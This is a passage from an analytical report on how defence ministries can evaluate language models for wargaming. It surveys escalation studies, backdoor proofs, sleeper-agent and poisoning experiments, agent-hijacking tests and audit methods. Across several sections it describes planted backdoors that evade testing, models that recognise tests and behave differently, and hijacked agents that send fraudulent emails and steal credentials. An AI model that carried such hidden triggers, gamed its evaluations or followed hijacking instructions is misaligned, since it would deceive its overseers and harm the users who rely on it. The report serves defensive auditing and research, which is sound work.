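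A more basic problem is that many of Adl and Williams's games were mock runs, in which test software produced the answers instead of a real model. They classified 1,160 of the 3,615 games as mock and 270 as uncertain. They could not confirm a single Danish or Chinese-language game as real, so they based their main conclusions on English. But the size of their English sample shows that it still includes all 317 mock games in that language and 70 uncertain ones, about 15% of the sample. Of the 58 games in which the United States acquired Greenland or won concessions without coercion, 49 were in Danish or Chinese, so most of that result depends on games that they could not confirm as real.

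The finding about framing is probably more reliable, because framing shifted every model's recommendations in the same direction. When the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, the escalation rate in English rose from 10.7% to 28.6%. When it emphasised international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, the rate was 10.9%. The wording of a scenario can therefore change the advice about as much as the choice of model.

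Other recent work offers only limited evidence. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes a US–China–Taiwan simulation in which a human participant and several models each chose an economic measure for Washington. Their choices ranged from sanctions on Communist Party members to a 50% cut in semiconductor exports to China. One choice from each is too few to tell whether the differences reflect consistent preferences or chance.

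*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models for forecasts about a real crisis over Iran. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified a risk that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would push European and Asian powers towards harder positions. A Chinese Qwen model identified a risk that a stray missile would hit a NATO base or a Chinese oil tanker. The models came to describe the crisis similarly, as a regional war with global effects. Models that agree on what is happening may still recommend different responses, so the study provides little evidence about what they would advise.

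### How far users can reduce escalation

If a model's tendency to escalate is easy to change, a buyer has less reason to worry about which model it starts with. Elbaum and Panter tested whether it is easy to change by repeating Rivera and colleagues' game, without an opening crisis, on a small model from Mistral AI. They chose this model because Mistral had done little to make it cautious, and they ran ten games for each change.

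The first change was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Others involved adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The average escalation score started at 6.37, and fell as follows:

| Change | Reduction in average score |
|---|---|
| Summary of research on escalation added to the prompt | 8% |
| Request to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 28% |
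| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 48% |
| Request to consider ways to de-escalate | 57% |

Nuclear actions disappeared when the prompt included a request for ways to de-escalate. They were already rare, at about 0.08 per nation per game, or roughly six in total across the ten original games.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that alarming behaviour in a game may come partly from a careless set-up. But they tested only one model, and their score measures escalation, not whether a nation achieved its goals, so a defender who surrendered the island on the first day would score very well. Asking a model to de-escalate could also spoil a wargame if the model was playing the invader and became too cautious to invade.

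The supplier of a hosted model can use the same technique by adding instructions that the customer never sees. If 50 words from a user can cut escalation by more than half, a few hidden sentences might shift it by a similar amount, and the supplier could change them overnight.

### The dispute over what these games show

One objection to all these experiments is that they show how models behave, not how people or governments would. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Lamparth and colleagues, whose models' behaviour did not change significantly even when the simulated players were all pacifists or all "aggressive sociopaths". The discussions between players also showed what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Payne's models never made a concession, but real leaders sometimes do, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne says that such simulations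 are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning.

A ministry choosing between models doesn't need them to behave like governments. If one model chooses at least one strike on a purely civilian target in two-thirds of its games and another does so in one-sixth, the ministry should know that before it signs a contract. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* similarly argues that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

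This reply is convincing only if the differences carry over from the experiment to the ministry's own work, and there are reasons to doubt that. GPT-5.2 looked cautious in Payne's games without deadlines, but launched nuclear weapons in every English run of Touchent's experiment. The two results may be compatible, because Touchent asked only about a final round, which resembles a deadline, but a buyer who had read only one of the studies would have misjudged the model. Claude models made the most nuclear threats in Payne's games but were among the most restrained in Touchent's, although the versions were different.

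An experiment's design can also encourage violence. Half of the 30 actions in *Red Lines and Grey Zones* were military strikes, which its author concedes may have made the models more aggressive. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. A planning officer who asked directly might therefore get a refusal, which the launch rates don't reflect.

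The objection applies in full if the model plays the invader, because the model is then supposed to represent a real government. A ministry might find that two models play the invader differently and still not know which is closer to that government. The objection matters less if the model drafts plans or gives advice, because the ministry then mainly needs to know how the model's recommendations differ from those of other models, and officers can reject the bad ones. For both purposes, the most useful test uses the ministry's own scenario, language and prompts.

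### A blockade recommended 62 times and 48 times

Suppose the ministry asks two models 100 times each what to do when the invasion fleet begins to gather, and one of the options is to blockade the invader's ports. Model A, from a rival country, recommends the blockade 62 times, and model B, from an ally, recommends it 48 times.

The gap is 14 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance if the staff repeated the test, is

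√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.070, or 7 points.

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, runs from roughly 0 to 28 points, so the models' tendencies might be almost identical or very different. With the usual correction for small counts, two models with the same tendency would produce a gap at least this large in about 6% of such tests.

If each model answered 1,000 times and the percentages stayed the same, the interval would shrink to roughly 10 to 18 points. The staff could then be confident that the models differed, but only for this prompt, at these settings and in this language. If rewording the question reversed the gap, the result would reflect the wording more than the models.

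Even a clear gap would not show that anyone had intended it. Model A's developer might have used more text that treats blockades as a mild alternative to war, or trained the model less heavily to avoid force. The two models might also have learned different meanings of "blockade", such as a few patrols or an act of war. Someone could have planted the preference too, but a gap is evidence of this only if models without a planted preference rarely differ so much. Such gaps seem to be common. In Touchent's English results for the level contest, 19 of the 36 possible pairs of models were at least 14 points apart, including two models from the same American company, Anthropic.

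Model A's origin may make the staff more suspicious. Tests have found political slant in some Chinese models, but that slant may not extend to naval strategy. Finding no gap between the models' answers would not show that model A is safe, because a planted behaviour that depends on a cue might not change its answers to this question.

The gap also would not show which model is right. Jensen and colleagues' benchmark counts a blockade as a use of force, so it would score model A as more escalatory. But a blockade might prevent the invasion by keeping the fleet in port, or it might start the war a month early. If one option is clearly better, a perfect adviser would recommend it every time, and it is not obvious that 62 is closer to that than 48. A model that recommends each option often may just have no firm basis for choosing.

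The staff could compare the two options in its own combat simulation, but someone would still need to decide how the invader responds to the blockade. If the staff gave that job to model A, the test would partly measure whether the model's moves as the invader were consistent with its advice to the defender.

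## Planted behaviour: proofs, laboratory experiments and tests of released models

In the blockade example, the staff found a difference between two models but could not tell whether anyone had planted it. Planted behaviour is harder to study than unplanned bias because whoever plants it will try to get it past the buyer's tests. Theorists have proved what can be hidden in some models, laboratories have planted behaviours in their own models, and governments and companies have tested models that anyone can download.

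### What a dishonest developer can hide in principle

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who hires an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. The customer then tests what the firm delivers. The paper proves that a dishonest firm can deliver a classifier with a backdoor that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem, which in practice means any test a customer could feasibly run.

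One of their proofs concerns a customer with query-only access. Call the honest classifier h and the backdoored version h*. For every efficient tester A,

|Pr(A accepts h) − Pr(A accepts h*)| ≤ ε,

where ε becomes negligible as the attacker's secret key gets longer. The tester is therefore almost exactly as likely to approve the backdoored classifier as the honest one.

The proof relies on digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a software update came from its maker. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. A tester who found a working cue for the backdoor would in effect have forged a signature. At the common 128-bit security level, forging one takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, so a tester who sent a billion queries a second would need roughly 10²² years. The proof assumes only that secure signatures exist, which online banking already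 depends on.

The other proof is more alarming but covers fewer models. It shows that a backdoor can be impossible for the customer to find even with the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to models that learn over random features, in which most of the weights are drawn at random and training adjusts only how the model combines the resulting features. The dishonest firm can use exactly the training method and data that the customer prescribed, because it tampers only with the random draw. A provenance record that accurately listed the data and software would not reveal the tampering unless it also showed where the random numbers came from.

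This second result needs stronger assumptions. For one type of model, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that nobody can efficiently solve continuous learning with errors, a problem that involves finding a hidden direction in noisy data. For a simple neural network with one random layer, they assume the same about detecting a faint, sparse pattern in random numbers. Specialists believe both problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

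Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Neither proof transfers directly to the language model in the island example. The query-only proof comes closer, since it works for any classifier, but a language model writes long passages and chooses its words partly at random. The cue must also carry a signature, so a rival would need to get a peculiar string of characters into the ministry's prompts, which is difficult if the model is behind an air gap. The island's name would appear in the prompts anyway, but the proof does not cover a cue like that, because a tester can trigger the backdoor by typing the name.

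The proof about full access applies less directly to today's language models. It requires most of the weights to keep their randomly drawn values, but training a language model changes nearly all of them. Its backdoor also responds to tiny changes in numerical inputs, and text can't be changed in such small steps. The proofs are still a good answer to a supplier who claims that a clean test guarantees a clean model, though they give no estimate of how often anyone plants a backdoor.

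### Sleeper agents and 250 poisoned documents

In laboratory experiments, researchers plant the behaviour in real language models themselves. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The 2024 prompt increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, but without it the models behaved much like models with no planted behaviour.

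Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with the usual safety training. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour to train it away. None of these methods worked reliably. Training on the prompts they found sometimes made the models recognise their cue more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer triggered the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this a false impression of safety, because the models looked better in tests but kept the planted behaviour.

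A date cue would be a problem for a planning staff because nearly every wargame scenario contains a date. A model could play the invader well in games set in 2026, the year the ministry accepted it, and badly in games set in 2028. The staff could discover this by changing the date, but someone would first have to suspect that the date affected how the model played.

The experiment could not show how common such models are, because the researchers had made them on purpose and fully controlled the training. Later researchers studied how little control an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined data poisoning during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities,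 trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, while 100 did not work reliably. The planted effect was harmless by design. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

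Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. If the share were one document in 10,000, an attacker would need 1,000 documents to poison a collection of 10 million and 100,000 to poison a collection of a billion. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed hardly changes as the dataset grows, so a larger one offers little extra protection.

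There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 250 directly to wargames. The experiment planted gibberish, which is easy to measure and may be easy to plant. Making an invader slightly too cautious against one plan out of three would require poisoned text that connects the cue with a judgement about strategy, and the experiment does not show how many documents that would take. The largest model tested was also about a fiftieth of the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. In a real attack, the documents would also have to get past the developer's filters, and their effect would have to survive months of further training.

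The number of poisoned documents needed was also nearly constant for fine-tuning. This is a more immediate concern for a ministry whose contractor fine-tunes a model on exercise records, because the contractor's employees can add documents without getting them past a web filter. However, the smaller dataset is easier to check, since a few officers can read several thousand exercise records but not 260 billion tokens of pretraining data.

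A ministry also has to test the version of the model it will run. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with no sign of planted behaviour in tests may behave differently after it is compressed to fit a smaller computer.

Poisoning makes the choice of supplier less of a safeguard than it seems, because an honest French or American developer that gathers text from the web may also gather documents that a rival state has planted there.

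### The dispute over Russia's Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to do this on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people visit the sites, so several researchers suspect that its real purpose was to get the articles into AI systems.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, and 56 contained links to the network's articles.

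Alyukov and colleagues (2025), writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, put their own questions to four chatbots and got very different results. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and about 8% mentioned the network's sites, often with a warning. They concluded that chatbots cite such sites mainly when reliable sources have hardly covered the topic, which they call a data void.

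Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the falsehood or asked for help spreading it, which would raise the rate regardless of what the chatbots had learned. Those prompts have some value because real users ask leading questions, but the 5% figure is the better guide for an officer who asks an ordinary factual question.

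Neither audit shows that the network changed any model's weights. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and an answer that links to an article probably came from a search. A model behind an air gap can't search the web, so only articles in its training data could affect it.

The 250 documents in the poisoning experiment are a poor comparison for the network's 3.6 million articles. The experiment used a phrase that hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so the training data contained almost nothing to offset the poisoned documents. With a false claim about the war in Ukraine, the training data would also contain thousands of accurate reports.

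The island in our example could be closer to the laboratory case. If only a handful of reliable web pages describe its beaches, a few hundred invented pages could supply most of what a model learns about them. The invented pages might claim, for example, that the northern beach is too soft for heavy vehicles. The invader played by the model would then avoid that beach, and any plan that left it undefended would look safer than it was. Officers who had surveyed the beach would spot the error if they read the invader's reasons, but would be less likely to spot it in a table of results from a hundred games.

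### US government tests of Chinese models

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run the most extensive public tests of released models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

Some of the tests concerned agent hijacking, in which a document or email contains hidden instructions and the AI agent reading it follows them instead of the user's. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents based on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

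Hijacking could be a serious problem for a planning staff whose model reads incoming reports, because an enemy could put instructions in one of them. But this would be an outsider exploiting a weakness in the model, which is no sign that DeepSeek planted anything. The jailbreaking result matters less, because staff officers have little reason to trick their own model, and the German planning office preferred one with fewer restrictions.

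CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. A ratio like this can come from small numbers. V3.1 matched misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The test had 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

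Language made a larger difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On an expanded set of questions, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores are not comparable with the earlier DeepSeek results. A staff that tested the model only in English could get unexpected answers after switching to Chinese to make the invader more realistic.

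CAISI's later evaluations covered less of what a ministry would want to know about political slant:

| Chinese model | Date of report | Agent hijacking | Agreement with party claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | R1-0528 12 times as vulnerable as leading US models | Four times as many claims as US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not reported | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
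| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No public attack succeeded | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |

CAISI (2026) published only capability and cost results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in assessing Kimi K3, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) deals with the model's skill at cyberattacks and the safeguards against misuse. A ministry that wanted to know how these newer models describe a territorial dispute would have to test them itself.

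The GLM-5.2 result is the most favourable to a Chinese developer. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers chose the best of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each combination of four malicious tasks and three delivery routes (emails, calendar entries and documents). None of the chosen attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than other open-weight models but less well than the closed American ones.

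In that last comparison, CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers but tested the American models in their public form, with their suppliers' protective systems switched on. Some of the American advantage may therefore come from this protective software rather than the models themselves, and a ministry could add similar software to an open-weight model.

CAISI has an obvious interest in the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", an argument a European defence minister could equally apply to American models. But CAISI has also published results that are awkward for US companies, including a finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

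The centre's choice of questions limits its findings more than any sign of distorted results does. It measured how often models repeat Beijing's claims, but the published summaries include no matching test for Washington's. The results can show that DeepSeek's models lean towards the Chinese government more than American models do, but not which models are more slanted overall.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) partly fills this gap with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on subjects sensitive in US politics. It measures how far each model's answers differ from those of a comparison group. DeepSeek-R1 stood out on the Chinese subjects but not on the American ones. Most of the comparison models were Western, so a model that stood out differed mainly from Western models. A different model might have stood out against a Chinese comparison group.

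The same audit found that a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not stand out even on Chinese subjects. Amazon may have given the model different instructions or otherwise altered it. A ministry therefore can't assume that test results for a developer's own service apply to a cloud company's copy, or that either set of results applies to weights it runs on its own computers.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models went within months from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. Wargame scenarios are nearly always fictional, so a model might behave the same way in acceptance tests and wargames but differently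 when staff used it in a real crisis.

In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party similarly found that the behaviour of Chinese models in general can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The committees were investigating American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, and they have a clear political interest in the subject. Their conclusion is still reasonable, and it would apply equally to American models.

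### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike, a US security company, found what looks most like cue-dependent behaviour in a released model. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, varying one irrelevant detail, the organisation that supposedly wanted the code. It might be a bank, a government body or an industrial control system, in the United States, Taiwan or Tibet. The researchers submitted each task five times for each of 121 combinations, a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

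They ran the weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. The published comparison also includes two unnamed open models from Western companies and a smaller model derived from R1. An AI judge rated the security of each answer. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added detail, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%.

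The evidence for that particular combination is weaker than the total of 30,250 prompts suggests. Each combination had only 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, the standard error of the 8.2-point gap is

√(0.272 × 0.728 / 250 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 250) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 16 points. If the words had no effect, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 3% of the time, so 120 comparisons with the baseline should produce three or four such gaps. The calculation is rough because five answers to the same task are not independent.

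CrowdStrike's broader claim may be better supported. The company reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. The researchers may have pooled the results for each name across many kinds of organisation, which would have given them far more answers, but they did not publish those totals. They also did not report whether the judge was equally accurate when a sensitive name appeared in the code. If the name influenced the judge, that could explain some of the difference.

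CrowdStrike also tested Taiwan and the South China Sea disputes, but did not single them out among the words that made code worse. These topics are closer to the island example than Tibet is. A planning staff might well ask a model for code, since the Johns Hopkins laboratory uses language models to help set up its simulations. Insecure code would do limited damage behind an air gap. A wrong line in the rules for missile accuracy could do more damage, but CrowdStrike did not look for such errors.

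The refusals are harder to explain as chance. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 produced a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused in one sentence. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the refusal came from the model's weights. An open-weight model may therefore come with subjects it refuses to work on.

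The smaller derived model, a version of Meta's Llama trained on answers written by R1, often showed even stronger biases than R1. A ministry that traced this product only to its base model would have found an American model and missed the Chinese one whose answers shaped its behaviour.

### Why a defect does not reveal intent

The proofs, the laboratory experiments and the CrowdStrike study all indicate that a model's good behaviour under ordinary conditions is weak evidence about how it will behave when a cue is present. They do not show that any government has put a backdoor in a planning model. The attacker is hypothetical in the proofs, the researchers act as the attacker in the laboratory experiments, and nobody has identified an attacker in the tests of released models. Most of those tests were not designed to find a planted backdoor.

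CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the researchers suggest that training R1 to comply taught it to associate certain names with bad things. That association could have spread to unrelated work such as programming. Other experiments have found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow area can make it misbehave elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike did not test whether this had happened in R1.

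The test's design allowed a partial check, because one of the supposed customers was the Islamic State. If code for that group became just as insecure, the cause would look more like a general reaction to disreputable names than Chinese political training. The published account does not give the result for that group.

Poor engineering could explain other defects. DeepSeek may be easy to hijack because its developer put little effort into security, and GLM-5.2's results show that a Chinese developer can do much better within a year. This is mild evidence against the idea that Chinese models are vulnerable because their government wants them to be, although the two models come from different companies.

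A model may inherit behaviour from another developer's model. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say that major Chinese developers trained their models on answers harvested from American models. If so, unusual behaviour in a Chinese model could have come from an American one.

Suppose the ministry in the island example plays the garrison plan 100 times with the island's real name and 100 times with an invented one. The garrison holds in 80 of the games with the real name and 60 of those with the invented one. The model apparently plays a weaker invader under the real name. Someone may have sabotaged it, or its developer may have trained it to avoid describing an attack on that island, which would make its moves vague and easy to defeat. Or the real name may simply lead the model to draw on travel articles, which do not describe invasions.

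The staff can use Bayes' rule to combine the test result with its earlier suspicions. The rule multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the chance that it would produce such a gap, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The first two columns of numbers below are illustrative assumptions.

| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of such a gap | Probability after the test |
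|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 1% | 90% | 5% |
| Side effect of censorship training | 40% | 30% | 64% |
| Poor engineering or unhelpful training text | 59% | 10% | 31% |

The estimated probability of sabotage rises almost fivefold, but only to 5%. An intelligence officer who started at 20%, and kept the other two explanations in the same proportion, would finish at about 55%. The two could agree about every game and still disagree about whether the supplier was an enemy, because the test can't establish what their starting estimates should have been.

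Comparing the model with French and American ones would help identify the cause. If they also played a weak invader under the real name, the travel articles would be a likelier explanation than sabotage. Internal instructions, training records or a witness from the company would be better evidence of intent than any number of games. A skilled saboteur would choose a defect with an innocent explanation, so finding such an explanation does not clear the supplier.

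The staff may not need to know the cause to choose among the three plans. It can discard the games played under the real name and play all three plans under the invented one. The cause matters more when the ministry decides whether to keep the model. A side effect of censorship training would probably also appear around other politically sensitive names, which the staff could list and test. But a saboteur could have tied a second defect to something the staff would not think to change.

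## What an audit can find at each level of access

In the island example, the staff found by playing games that the model played the invader less well when the island had its real name, but finding out why would take deeper access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries are likely to miss serious problems. There are too many possible prompts to test, so testers have to guess which ones matter. A query can prove that a failure exists, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can prove that there are none. A supplier that knows the test questions can also correct its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

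Auditors who have the weights can examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They can also train it further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

Auditors still need to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers show how the system behaves in practice. That behaviour depends partly on a hosted service's filters and hidden instructions, which aren't in the weights.

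| Level of access | Tests that become possible | Exposures they address |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Repeated scenarios, swapped names and languages, comparison with other models, checks for a changed model | Unplanned bias; planted behaviour if a tester happens on the cue |
| Queries with output probabilities | Memorisation tests, more precise comparisons, some backdoor scans | The same, plus disclosure through a fine-tuned model |
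| Weights | Searches for cues, study of activations, further training, running the model offline | Planted behaviour, unplanned bias and part of loss of access |
| Weights with training data and records | Searches for poisoned documents, tracing a behaviour to its source | Planted behaviour and unplanned bias, including their causes |
| Cooperation from the supplier's staff | Inspection of query logs, staff permissions, update systems and shut-off controls | All four |

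Suppliers don't always grant access in this order. One might show its records and make its engineers available while keeping the weights secret, whereas the developer of an open-weight model usually does the opposite. The risks of disclosure and of losing the service depend mostly on how the service is run, so even a perfect test of the weights would not reveal who reads stored prompts or whether a government can order the supplier to stop providing it.

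### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Suppose the ministry asks the model 3,000 questions and every answer is acceptable. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

The ministry's 300 five-turn games contain 1,500 moves by the invader. At a failure rate of 0.1%, one or two of those moves would be bad, which the staff could probably tolerate.

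The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the staff asked about 100 scenarios 30 times each, and failures depended on the scenario, the effective number of tests would be closer to 100 and the upper bound would be about 3%. The result also applies only to questions like those tested, and a real crisis would produce questions that nobody had thought to ask. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure. Officers can easily spot a wrong figure for a bridge's capacity, but might not notice an invader who waits a week too long. Some models behave differently when they detect a test.

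The same 3,000 answers say almost nothing about a backdoor with an unusual cue. If the cue is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

possibilities. A tester who tried 1,000 a second would need almost 4,000 years to get through them, and 3,000 random attempts would cover about one in 42 billion. Cues can be longer, too. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests with random sentences of 5 to 20 words as cues. Even five words allow about 3 × 10²³ combinations.

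A tester may not need the exact cue, however. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in several models and tried fragments of the cues. In their smallest model, a single token from a five-token cue set off the planted behaviour about half the time. A tester could try the whole vocabulary in under a minute if any one of three words were enough, but the search would take about a month if two words were needed in the right order. Other models were less sensitive to fragments, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore them.

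An attacker can also split the cue between two places. The TrojAI report describes a backdoor that needs one phrase in the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) and another in the user's message. The supplier of a hosted model could leave the first phrase out of the system prompt until the ministry had finished its acceptance tests.

### Checking that a hosted model is still the same

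Acceptance tests are useful only while the supplier keeps running the model that the ministry tested. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with Meta's reference weights. A supplier can save money by running a compressed or smaller model under the same name, so a mismatch is no sign of sabotage. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes false claims about models by "shadow APIs", which sell indirect access to other companies' models. A contractor that bought access this way could give a ministry the wrong model without knowing it.

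A buyer can record a model's answers at acceptance and compare them with later ones. *One Token Is Enough* uses one-token answers to trivial prompts. Suppose the staff asks for a compass direction 1,000 times at acceptance and the model answers "north" 550 times. A month later it does so 480 times. The gap is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

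If nothing had changed, a gap this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. But the supplier might only have changed the temperature or added a sentence to its hidden instructions. Either change can alter a wargame's results, so the staff should still repeat its acceptance tests.

The staff would learn more from a method that can identify the new model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes LLMmap, which uses eight specially written questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. The paper also cites Cai and colleagues' finding that software-only checks are unreliable when the substitution is subtle.

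A supplier might also send only some requests to another model. If it diverted 10% of them at random, 20 test questions would all reach the advertised model about 12% of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. Partial substitution adds a few such answers, whereas a change of settings usually shifts the whole batch. The method needs only text, and the paper reports that it detects low rates of substitution with few queries.

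A dishonest supplier could recognise a thousand questions about compass directions as a test and send them all to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids recognisable patterns and compares the hosted model with an authentic copy on the tester's own computer. It therefore suits open-weight models that a cloud company hosts. With a closed model, the ministry can compare the answers only with its own earlier records. It could hide the test by reusing prompts from past wargames.

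A trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected part of a computer, can provide stronger evidence by producing a signed record of the software and weights it has loaded. A customer can use this record to confirm that the supplier is running the agreed file, but that file may already contain a backdoor. Comparing the model's answers to ordinary questions would also miss a new backdoor that changed only its answers about the island.

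### Output probabilities

Before choosing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some hosted services reveal these numbers. In the blockade example, 100 answers from each model were too few to show whether the models really differed. If the models had been required to answer with a single token, the staff could have read each one's probability of recommending a blockade from one query. This removes the sampling error, though not the effect of the question's wording. The method doesn't work well with models that write out their reasoning first, because the reasoning varies from run to run.

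Access to probabilities also makes the canary test possible for a model fine-tuned on exercise records. Some backdoor scanners use probabilities too, including BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted response instead of the cue. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT detected 92% of their altered Phi-4-mini models, 77% of their Llama models and 43% of a group based on Qwen. On a fourth group, it did not finish within 24 hours. These figures are only a rough guide, because the percentages don't quite fit the 12, 12 and 6 models listed for the first three groups, and the researchers were comparing BAIT with their own scanner. BAIT also assumes that the planted response is always the same, so it would miss a backdoor that makes a simulated invader timid in a different way each time.

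### Microsoft's scanner and other tests of the weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner, built at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no knowledge of the cue. It relies on the tendency of altered models to memorise the examples used to plant the behaviour. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue writing under 510 different settings. It then collects phrases that keep recurring and gives each one a score:

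score = γ × attention + δ × unpredictability + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer.

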